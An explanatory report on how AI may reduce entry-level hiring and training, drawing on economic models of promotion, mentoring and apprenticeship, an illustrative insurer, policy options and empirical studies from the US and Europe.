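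Faster learning can also lower a beginner's pay. People accept low wages in a junior post because it may lead to a senior one, and if promotion comes sooner, they will accept even less. This result depends on seniors and juniors doing interchangeable work. In a version of the model where their work is complementary, seniors become less scarce and earn a smaller premium for their experience. Promotion is then worth less, so firms have to pay juniors more from the start.

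All these changes reduce the number of juniors if the amount of work is fixed. If lower costs attract enough new business, junior hiring can rise instead. The supply of experienced people can't grow immediately, so new firms have to take on beginners.

### Hiring freezes and lost cohorts

The cut in junior hiring is deepest at the start. When the new tool arrives, the insurer still has 25 seniors, who together now settle 62.5 claims an hour instead of 50. That leaves 37.5 claims an hour for juniors, enough work for 30 of them. The insurer therefore cuts its juniors from 50 to 30, although it will eventually need 40. As seniors leave, the number of juniors rises to about 33 in the second year and 35 in the third.

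Half of the lost junior posts therefore come back, but mostly for people who finish school later. Friebel and colleagues call the people who look for a first job during the freeze a "lost cohort".

A larger shock can make hiring swing. With the values from one of the paper's simulations, the number of juniors falls from 43 to 1, jumps to 40 in the next period, drops to 26 and then settles near 30. The freeze leaves the firm short of seniors, so it hires a large group of juniors, who later become a surplus of seniors. But under these values, 79% of juniors learn the senior job and 41% of seniors leave in each period, so a period must last several years. With the insurer's annual figures, hiring would swing like this only if a senior were more than 10.5 times as productive as a junior. At an ordinary insurer, a sharp cut followed by a slow recovery seems more likely.

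Where seniors and juniors do complementary work, the few juniors hired during a freeze may be lucky, because they reach senior posts when seniors are scarce and well paid. The next group is hired easily, but its members later compete with one another.

The model probably understates how much beginners lose if they can't get a junior post. It assumes that competition for these posts lowers pay until a post is worth no more over a lifetime than the alternatives, so those who miss out are no worse off. But the recession studies in the previous section found losses lasting ten years or more.

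### When agents fill the senior posts

Friebel and colleagues consider only people in senior posts. The extension to agents below is not in their paper, but it needs only one change to the formula.

Suppose agents fill a share a of senior posts and never leave. Only the people in the other posts need replacing, so the number of departures falls from d_h to (1 − a) × d_h for every senior post. The number of juniors per senior post then falls to

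(1 − a) × S.

| Agents' share of senior posts | Seniors who leave each year | Juniors per senior post | Juniors at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| Half | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insurer could reach the middle row without dismissing any seniors. If it filled each post a senior left with an agent, agents would hold half the posts within about four years, and the insurer would promote nobody during that time.

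An outdated agent wouldn't create an opening either, because the insurer would replace it with a newer one. The key number in the formula is how many senior posts still go to people.

These figures cover only the juniors the insurer needs as future seniors. It might employ more if juniors handled simple claims more cheaply than agents. But if it kept all 50 juniors while agents filled half the senior posts, four juniors would qualify each year for two openings. Employment figures would look healthy even though an entry-level job had become half as likely to lead to a senior post.

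### Fewer places with the best teachers

Juniors who find work can also lose out. In Ide's model, every beginner finds work, but automation moves some of them from excellent mentors to weaker ones.

An expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I beginners to do the rest. The best experts pass their skill on to several people, while the weakest train nobody. In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of

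(N − I)^θ,

where θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

Now suppose machines learn to do more of the tasks, so that each expert needs a fraction x fewer beginners. If the newly automated tasks number Δ, then x = Δ ÷ (N − I), and after n generations

output with the new machines ÷ output without them = (m/h)^Δ × (1 − x)^(θ − 1) × (1 − x)^(θn).

Here m is a machine's productivity at a task and h is a beginner's. The first term is a gain, because machines do the tasks better. The second is also a gain, because top experts need fewer beginners, and those they no longer need go to weaker experts, who can then run their own projects. The third is a loss that grows over time, because these beginners learn less and later have less to teach.

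In Ide's illustration, an expert goes from training 1.7 beginners to 1.2. Output jumps by 68%, but in the third generation after the change it is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

Beginners can't borrow to pay top experts for training, so the most they can offer is to work for free. These experts therefore ignore part of the value of their teaching and replace too many beginners with machines. This can make society worse off overall, depending on how much weight it gives to future generations.

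The June 2026 version of the paper includes some rough growth estimates. With θ at 0.5, an immediate output gain of y disappears within one generation if the number of beginners per expert falls by

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + y)².

Ide converts a cautious forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu into an output gain of 1.18% from AI. A 2.3% fall in training places would cancel that gain. A more optimistic forecast by Aghion and Bunel implies a gain of 11.67%, and training places would have to fall by 19.8% to cancel it.

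Ide also checks the model against American history, using the number of workers per first-level manager as a stand-in for beginners per expert. That ratio was 1.56 in 1990 and 1.31 in 2010. If people spend 22 years as beginners and 22 as experts, the model predicts annual growth of 1.02% with the 1990 ratio and 0.62% with the 2010 ratio. Actual output per person grew by 1.56% a year between 1990 and 2025. A 10% fall from the 2010 ratio would reduce predicted growth from 0.62% to about 0.37%. A 24% fall would stop growth from passing on skill, though it would take a fall of about 40% if experts also come up with new ideas.

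The ratio of workers to managers is a crude measure of training, since many people work under a manager without learning the manager's job. Ide cites better evidence that good colleagues matter, from research by Emanuel and colleagues on software engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced ones received more feedback and later wrote better code. But nobody has yet tracked whether AI is moving juniors to worse mentors. It could even move them to better ones, because if AI saved experts enough supervision time, the best experts could run more projects and train more people.

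The prediction of slower growth also depends on the assumption that only people carry tacit knowledge. Ide notes that AI may be able to store and apply such knowledge at scale. If an agent learned the methods of the country's best claims handler, every insurer could rent that agent, and her methods would spread without insurers training any juniors. Copyable experience might then speed up growth while removing the junior jobs through which people usually enter the trade.

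### Paying for training with simple work

Even an excellent mentor needs a reason to take on a junior. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. That income covers the cost of training her before a rival can hire her away. If clients can use AI to review the contracts, the firm loses that income.

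Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, calculate how much of this simple work AI can take over before training stops being worthwhile. Their answer depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a beginner who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training remains at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

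As in Ide's model, the apprentice can't pay for her training up front. She can't simply promise to pay later either, so her employer has a reason to teach her slowly, while she still works for low pay (Kellogg Insight, 2026).

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Let V be the hourly output of a trained senior, r the interest rate and T the length of the training in years. The apprentice receives nothing beyond her living costs until she finishes, and then earns V. With s years to go, that future wage is worth only V × e^(−rs) to her now. If she could already earn more than that elsewhere, she would leave, so the employer can't teach her enough to produce more than V × e^(−rs). She therefore starts at V × e^(−rT), and over the whole period the employer gains

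V × T × e^(−rT).

This is largest when T = 1/r, which means that she starts out producing V/e.

If a senior produces $60 worth of work an hour and the interest rate is 10%, training lasts ten years and the apprentice starts out producing about $22 an hour. An agent that can do work worth up to $20 an hour doesn't interfere with this training, because the apprentice already produces more than that on her first day. The ratio of the senior's output to the agent's is 60 ÷ 20, or 3.

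If the agent improves enough to produce $30 an hour, the ratio falls to 2. The employer now has to teach her enough to produce $30 an hour before she is useful, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for her labor. Training lasts about seven years, and the employer's gain falls by 6%. If the agent produces $50 an hour, training lasts less than two years and the gain falls by 59%. If the agent knows everything the senior knows, the ratio is 1 and the employer has no knowledge left to exchange.

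Apprentices would benefit from shorter training if someone still offered it, because they would reach senior pay sooner. AI could also raise what seniors produce. If good tools made a senior worth $90 an hour, she would again be worth three times as much as a $30 agent. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight as a race between an effect that shrinks the employer's profit and one that increases it. Copyable experience makes the shrinking effect more likely to win, because agents would keep acquiring the skills that set seniors apart.

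### Would AI tutors bring juniors back?

AI might make training so cheap that firms no longer needed much simple work to pay for it. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, workers with an AI assistant performed as well after two months as workers without one did after eight to ten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that people could also practice on simulated cases, which would help them master the work sooner and discover what they are good at. An insurer could have a beginner decide old claims and then show her what happened years later. She might see more cases of hidden leaks in a month than her predecessors saw in two years.

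How beginners use AI matters a great deal. Friebel and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to AI improved high school students' immediate work in mathematics but lowered their exam scores once they lost access.

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) describes similar worries in South Korea, based on interviews with eight software students or recent graduates and six senior engineers. Seniors now use AI to do much of the work they once gave to beginners, such as fixing small bugs. Beginners miss out on the struggle through which earlier engineers learned, and AI use is so normal in university classes that it is hard for one student to opt out. Seniors and juniors also see the problem differently, so neither group corrects it. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, and none of the juniors had started work, so the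 study is better evidence of how the problem could arise than of how common it is.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) suggests that firms may keep entry-level posts but expect new recruits to solve problems and evaluate work independently, as seniors do. Someone who had practiced on good simulations might meet that standard, but she would have trained before any firm hired her, at her own or her school's expense.

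Better tutors also wouldn't create more senior posts, though they would help juniors who would otherwise fail to qualify. In Friebel and colleagues' formula, faster learning reduces the number of juniors a firm needs. If agents filled half the insurer's senior posts and a tutor doubled the speed of learning, the insurer would need only 12 or 13 juniors instead of 50.

### Would firms need people to check the agents?

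*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that checking will become the scarcest kind of work. Agents rapidly become cheaper to use as computing improves, but how cheaply people can verify the results is limited by human time and experience. Firms would then have people decide what they want, agents do it, and other people check it and take responsibility.

Checking agents' work could support a fair number of juniors. If agents settled all of the insurer's 100 claims an hour and a senior spent six minutes checking each one, the insurer would need ten seniors. At two juniors per senior, it would also need 20 juniors to replace them over time, for a total of 30 people, down from 75. If the insurer checked only one claim in ten, it would need one senior and two juniors.

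Firms may check less than they should. An insurer that skips checks saves money immediately, but if it wrongly refuses an honest customer's claim, the customer bears much of the cost and may never complain. Using another agent to check is cheaper, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that AI systems can share blind spots, so the second agent may miss the same mistakes.

The supply of checkers could also shrink, because people learn to recognize bad decisions partly by making decisions themselves. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that if fewer juniors gain deep experience, checking will become more expensive, and firms may then stop checking in fields where they now do it. Higher pay would attract people to the work, but they would still need somewhere to learn it.

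*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) proposes a career ladder built around checking AI's work. A call center worker would start by answering calls, move on to difficult cases that the AI passes to her, then evaluate the AI's work, design its conversations and finally supervise operations. The paper leaves open whether firms would pay to create such ladders. It's also unclear whether someone can learn to judge claims mainly by reading an agent's decisions. Simulated claims might help, because a trainee could make her own decision before seeing the agent's.

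The need for people to check agents' work will probably shrink as agents become more reliable, though perhaps slowly in work where mistakes take years to appear. That need is a good reason for firms to keep some juniors, but it gives little assurance that there will be as many entry-level jobs as before.

### Would a shortage of seniors restore hiring?

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because in ten years nobody would have learned anything. In Friebel and colleagues' model, a shortage of seniors leads firms to hire juniors again, which seems somewhat reassuring.

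But firms in the model hire those juniors to do leftover work that the remaining seniors can't finish, not as an investment. Even when seniors who rose through the firm are more productive than outsiders, firms hire no extra juniors just to train them, because a junior's future value to the firm is less than her current wage. If agents could do the leftover work, the insurer would rent more agents to cover the shortage.

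Training ahead of a shortage is also expensive. Suppose a junior costs the insurer $10,000 a year more than an agent that does the same work. With the earlier figures, each junior has an 8% chance a year of becoming a senior at the insurer, so producing one senior takes 12.5 years of junior employment on average, at an extra cost of $125,000. A rival could then hire that senior without paying any of this cost, which is the poaching problem Becker described.

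Some firms would still pay to train juniors, especially firms whose seniors need to know a lot about the firm itself. Others would wait for someone else to do the training. Hiring might therefore not recover until the shortage of seniors was severe, and new recruits would then need years to learn the job. Firms would have a strong reason to spend those years improving their agents.

### Subsidies for training

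A government could pay the insurer the missing $10,000 a year for each junior. That would directly address the poaching problem, since taxpayers would pay for skills that any employer could use. During a temporary hiring freeze, a subsidy could also keep another ten people in work at the insurer whose junior staff fell from 50 to 30, until the number of posts recovered to 40. But if agents had permanently taken half the senior posts, subsidizing all 50 junior posts would train twice as many people as the insurer could promote.

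Ide's model supports more selective subsidies. Every beginner in it already has a job, so a payment for each junior would mostly fund jobs that would exist anyway. The money would do more good if it helped the best experts take on additional beginners. Ide also suggests taxes or limits on some tools that automate entry-level work. These might preserve good training places, but they would give up some of the immediate gains from automation, and governments would struggle to tell which tools do more harm than good.

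Money meant for training can fail to reach beginners, as it did in Britain. In 2017 the government introduced an apprenticeship levy, a payroll tax that large employers could get back only by spending it on apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from nearly 500,000 to about 375,000 in the next academic year, and many employers used their funds to train existing staff. Other rules changed at the same time, so the levy may not explain the whole fall. Still, an insurer with a similar fund might spend it on management courses for senior staff and hire no juniors.

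Public loans would address the obstacle in Ide's model, because a government can collect a share of later earnings through the tax system, as Australia has done with student loans since 1989. A beginner could live on such a loan while training under a top expert for little or no pay. But she would be less willing to borrow if agents were likely to reduce her future pay. In the earlier example, they cut the beginner's expected pay after twenty years from $70,000 to $54,000.

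### Longer training contracts

If the main obstacle is that trained people leave, a contract can require them to stay for a time or repay part of the training cost. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks found that such contracts reduced quitting among new drivers trained by an American trucking company.

An employer could train an apprentice quickly even under a long contract. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the employer holds back knowledge because the apprentice could leave with it. If she had to stay for five years anyway, the employer could teach her everything in the first year and benefit from her skill in the other four. But she could be stuck with a bad employer, or owe money for training that turned out to be worthless. Limiting the penalty for leaving early, and letting her leave freely if the firm failed to train her, would reduce these risks.

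Contracts that require juniors to stay after training could help only while seniors were still much more productive than agents. Once agents had copied most of the seniors' experience, an employer would have little of value left to teach and would gain little from making a trained person stay.

### Protected posts

A firm can also set aside work for juniors to learn on. In the model in *The Capability Transfer*, people become seniors only by practicing without assistance on work that AI doesn't yet cover, so a junior who passes all of that work to AI makes no progress toward becoming a senior. The paper proposes "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors do a share of the difficult work unaided. If they handled a tenth of the insurer's difficult claims at 80% of the usual quality, average quality on those claims would fall by 2%. That drop is modest, but a competitor could avoid it by hiring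 seniors trained at other firms.

Medicine avoids this problem by requiring supervised training. To get a license, American doctors must spend time as hospital residents, treating patients while they learn. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, helps pay hospitals for this training. The system trains beginners reliably, but it also limits their numbers. In 1997 Congress capped how many residents Medicare would fund at each hospital, and the caps have changed only slightly since.

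Claims handling has no equivalent of the residency. A government could require insurers to employ one junior for every two seniors, but the rule would fail if agents filled most senior posts, because an insurer with few human seniors would have to hire only a few juniors. Reserving some senior decisions for people might help beginners more. If the law required an experienced person to approve every decision to refuse a claim, insurers would have to replace those people as they left. With the figures used here, insurers would need two juniors for each senior post this law preserved.

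## Has AI already reduced entry-level employment?

Since late 2022, employment among young Americans has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, mainly because firms have hired fewer of them. AI probably caused part of this decline. Economists disagree about how much, because interest rates rose, many office jobs went remote and a hiring boom ended around the same time.

### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at any time.

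They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A task counts fully toward an occupation's exposure if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. Software development is in the most exposed group, and cleaning is in the least exposed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. So if an employer started with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and followed the average, it would now have 89. If those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, it would have 110. The shortfall is

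(110 − 89) ÷ 110 = 19%.

Nearly half of this 19% shortfall is growth that never happened, so fewer than 19% of the jobs disappeared. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. Fortune (2026) reported similar results from a dashboard that tracks the same kind of data. In the year to April 2026, employment fell by 0.2% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 0.1% in the least exposed.

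Firms reduced their young staff mainly by hiring fewer people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay in the two groups also hardly diverged, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. The reduction therefore mostly affected young people looking for jobs in exposed occupations, rather than those who already had one.

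The study also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do, since some users hand over a whole task and others work through it with the model. The decline for young workers was concentrated in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, and did not appear in those where they mostly work alongside the model. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for people aged 22 to 25. This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slowdown in office hiring would follow that pattern.

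### Firms that brought in AI

Exposure ratings describe what AI could do in an occupation, but a firm with highly exposed jobs might not use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, instead looked for firms that had adopted it, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements collected by the data company Revelio Labs. The May 2026 version of the paper covers 281,111 American firms.

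Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 198.8 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. A firm counted as an adopter if it had posted at least one of these. An insurer that advertised for an engineer to add a chatbot to its claims system would count, but not one whose claims handlers used ChatGPT on their own. The 10,433 adopters made up 3.7% of the firms and had about 16% of the jobs.

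The main comparison subtracts the change in junior employment at other firms from the change at adopters. The difference stayed close to zero through 2022 and began to fall in early 2023. After six quarters, junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. A stricter comparison of juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gave a relative decline of about 9%, so the cause was probably not something that hurt all of a firm's staff equally, such as losing a big customer.

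Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison predicted, while about one fewer departed. Adopters hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so the cut in hiring was closer to 25%. Hosseini and Lichtinger report an 80% cut because they divide by the average for all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as other firms. The net loss of three juniors per quarter adds up to about 26 over the nine quarters studied. That is a little over a tenth of the average adopter's 225 or so juniors, which roughly agrees with the 9% estimate.

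Junior employment began to fall before most adopters had advertised for anyone to bring in AI. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter from the beginning, even if it first advertised for AI staff in 2025. Only about 30 firms per month posted their first such advertisement before 2023, or roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior work and stopped hiring early to avoid layoffs later. Firms that later adopted AI may also have already been cutting junior jobs for another reason.

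An event study deals with this problem by aligning firms by the date each one adopted AI. Junior employment showed no unusual movement in the eight quarters before a firm's first advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence than the main comparison, but the data end in early 2025, so the 8% figure depends on the small group of firms that had adopted AI by early 2023, which may not be typical.

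After 2022, adopters also removed more of the tasks that AI could do from their junior job advertisements than other firms did, but not from their senior ones. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 percentage points, although the estimate is only marginally significant. This supports the idea that AI took over some of the juniors' work, since a smaller staff budget alone wouldn't explain the pattern.

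Other research on firms that adopt AI is more encouraging. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford economists, cites a study of business spending in which employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they bought AI services. That figure covers all staff, so junior employment could still have fallen, and growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites research by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

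### Did the decline start too early?

AI models could do much less in 2022 than they can now, so a decline that began then probably had other causes. To examine earlier trends, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a second set of firms with records going back to 2018. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points, the first 13 of which only reversed the earlier rise.

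The other 17 points are harder to attribute to the boom. Exposed occupations had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped at about that point, but it continued for more than three years.

In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted that AI was probably not the only cause of the early decline. When they allowed for changes in each firm's overall employment, the gap became significant only in 2024. AI models were much better and far more widely used by then, so the later date makes an AI effect more believable. But it also means something else probably caused much of the decline in 2023.

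These within-firm estimates have also become less certain. In August 2025, the estimated relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was 11.7 log points, or about 11%. With the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate from the revised data is 5.3 log points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the next most exposed group has held up better and is now 12.8 log points.

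### Interest rates and ordinary slowdowns

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two events.

However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates tend to be less exposed to AI. Higher rates hit construction hard, for example, and construction jobs have little AI exposure. Adjusting for sensitivity to rates therefore hardly changes the payroll result, as the second row of this table shows. The table compares employment growth among people aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018.

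| What the comparison allows for | Gap between most and least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software companies that depend on investors. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) uses government employment records and attributes up to a quarter of the decline in young workers' employment in exposed industries to interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected rate increases between 2015 and 2021. The increases in 2022 and 2023 were far larger, though, so firms might have reacted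 differently. The strongest argument against interest rates as the main cause is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

Young workers often do worse than older ones when hiring slows. To see whether the recent decline was unusual, Meng and Chen applied the same exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008. For people aged 22 to 24, they measured how far employment in exposed industries fell behind employment in other industries, then subtracted the same gap for people aged 35 to 44. The younger group's relative employment loss was about 16% in the recent period, 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008 one, both of which came before generative AI was in use.

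In the earlier recessions, exposed industries lost both younger and older workers. This time, employment of older workers in those industries held steady or rose slightly, as one might expect if firms were replacing only junior work. But young people also depend more on new hiring, so they could lose out in any period when few people are hired and few leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that low turnover can't be the whole explanation, because firms have hired too few young people in exposed jobs even to replace those who leave or grow older. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which people can enter before they turn 22.

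### Graduates and everyone else

Adjusting for education weakens the payroll result more than anything else in the table. Highly exposed occupations employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Comparing the two groups therefore partly compares graduates with non-graduates, and graduates could be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

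The smaller figure, which removes the effect of education, might understate the effect of AI. Universities teach a lot of codified knowledge, which language models handle well. If AI hurts graduates for that reason, removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

They also found that among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. The gap was visible up to age 30. Poor schooling among recent graduates can't easily explain this gap. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made less difference.

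Rising graduate unemployment is weak evidence that AI has reduced entry-level employment, though many news stories have relied on it. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. But Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that graduates had been losing ground relative to other workers for years before generative AI, and that the college majors most exposed to AI don't consistently have the worst outcomes.

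### Are ADP's customers typical?

ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many jobs exposed to AI to represent the whole country. It also includes only firms that survived the whole period. If young people found jobs at new companies, their employment would fall in ADP's data but not nationally.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, and the true gap could be zero.

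Most of the disagreement between the survey and the payroll data comes from education, health and public administration. In those sectors, young workers in exposed occupations did much better than others in the survey and slightly worse in the payroll data. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. In 2024, the Census Bureau also changed how it estimates immigration, which makes changes in the survey's employment totals less reliable. Comparing the raw number of people who answered the survey raises its overall gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still much smaller than the gap in the payroll data.

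Government records provide better support. Tucker's data, which match workers to their employers, show that employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell 12% over ten quarters, mainly because of reduced hiring. The records classify people by industry instead of occupation, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed. This rough measure could hide some of AI's effect, but it could also pick up problems that affect a whole industry.

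It seems safe to conclude that young people have lost ground in exposed office work, but less safe to apply the 19% figure to the whole country. The loss in finance matters most for people who might succeed the claims handler, because insurance is part of that sector.

### Working from home

A beginner learns partly by overhearing colleagues and asking quick questions, and a manager more easily notices when someone nearby is stuck. Working from home makes both harder, so it could make firms prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have mistaken this effect of remote work for an effect of AI, because the same occupations are exposed to both. The correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77, where 1 would mean they rank occupations identically.

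One study examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When analysed separately, AI and working from home looked equally harmful to junior hiring. By 2025, the junior share of hires had fallen about five percentage points more in occupations that were two standard deviations more exposed to either one. When the analysis included both, the effect of working from home remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

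Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than firms with similar jobs that did not. They cite Emanuel and colleagues, who attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019 to remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis with ADP's payroll data and got the opposite result. In occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the junior share of hires fell by about 1.1 percentage points by 2025. When they controlled for working from home, the decline grew to about 1.5 points and the effect of working from home disappeared. They think the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and classified people as junior by position and work history, while the payroll study used age.

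When AI and remote work affect nearly the same jobs, small differences in the data can determine which one appears responsible for a decline in employment. Jobs exposed to only one of them are more informative. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists mostly can't work from home, but AI can do many of their tasks. In the payroll data, among jobs that people can't do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in those exposed to AI than in the rest. This is good evidence that remote work can't account for the whole decline.

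Remote work and AI may both have reduced entry-level employment, and they may reinforce each other. A firm that manages its staff remotely puts more of its instructions and discussions in writing, which makes it easier to give the same work to an AI system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which firms that had adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. The distinction matters to beginners because firms could solve supervision problems by bringing people back to the office or managing them better, while cheaper AI would still compete with beginners wherever they worked.

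### Results from other countries

The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect so far comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combined large surveys of AI chatbot use with government records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive. Yet earnings and hours did not change measurably for the workers or workplaces that used chatbots. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years and found no effect in early-career jobs.

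Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, but the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes this as evidence that AI adoption was not the main cause.

The Danish results make it harder to attribute the whole American decline to AI, because they connect actual use to actual jobs. But if employers everywhere hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, comparing firms that use it with firms that don't would miss the effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger also defined adoption as building AI into a firm's work, which is different from encouraging employees to use a chatbot. The Danish results cover only about the first two years, when the American estimates within firms were just beginning to show a decline.

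In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues compared jobs within the same employer. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, the study's main result was that after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 rose slightly. American estimates that account for differences between firms range from about 5% to 12%, so the two countries may not be very different. The larger American figure of 19% doesn't account for those differences. Swedish law also favors long-serving staff when firms cut jobs, so young people could lose out even if AI played no part.

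Bouke Klein Teeselink found that firms in the United Kingdom that were highly exposed to AI reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. His study, like the payroll study, relies on exposure ratings, so Lambert and Schindler's argument about remote work also applies to it. In France, Palladino and colleagues found fewer young people hired into permanent posts in highly exposed jobs, but also fewer terminations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen, whose work appears in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), concluded that AI had not affected the youth labor market in Finland.

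The studies that find the largest declines mostly compare occupations or industries by how much of their work AI could do, which can count other problems in office work as effects of AI. Those that find little decline mostly compare people who use AI, or workplaces that encourage it, with others, which can miss effects that reach every firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is an important exception because it compares firms that adopted AI with other firms and still finds a decline.

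### Job advertisements

Job advertisements can show a change in hiring before employment figures do. Entry-level job advertisements in the United States fell by more than 35% between January 2023 and 2025, according to an analysis by Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger. In occupations whose AI exposure was ten points higher, demand for entry-level workers fell by a further 11%, while demand for senior workers rose by 7%.

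In the four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, the share of job advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience fell by about three percentage points more in occupations highly exposed to AI or remote work. So even when the number of jobs recovers, fewer of them may be open to beginners.

More recent American figures are better for occupations exposed to AI. According to SIEPR, the job site Indeed reported in July 2026 that job advertisements for software developers had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations. SIEPR doesn't break the figures down by seniority, so much of the growth could be in jobs for experienced developers. A March 2026 study at the Federal Reserve also found no sign that firms advertised fewer jobs after adopting AI, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger found a large fall at adopters from early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger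 defined adopters by a particular kind of advertisement, so the firms they counted may have been unusual.

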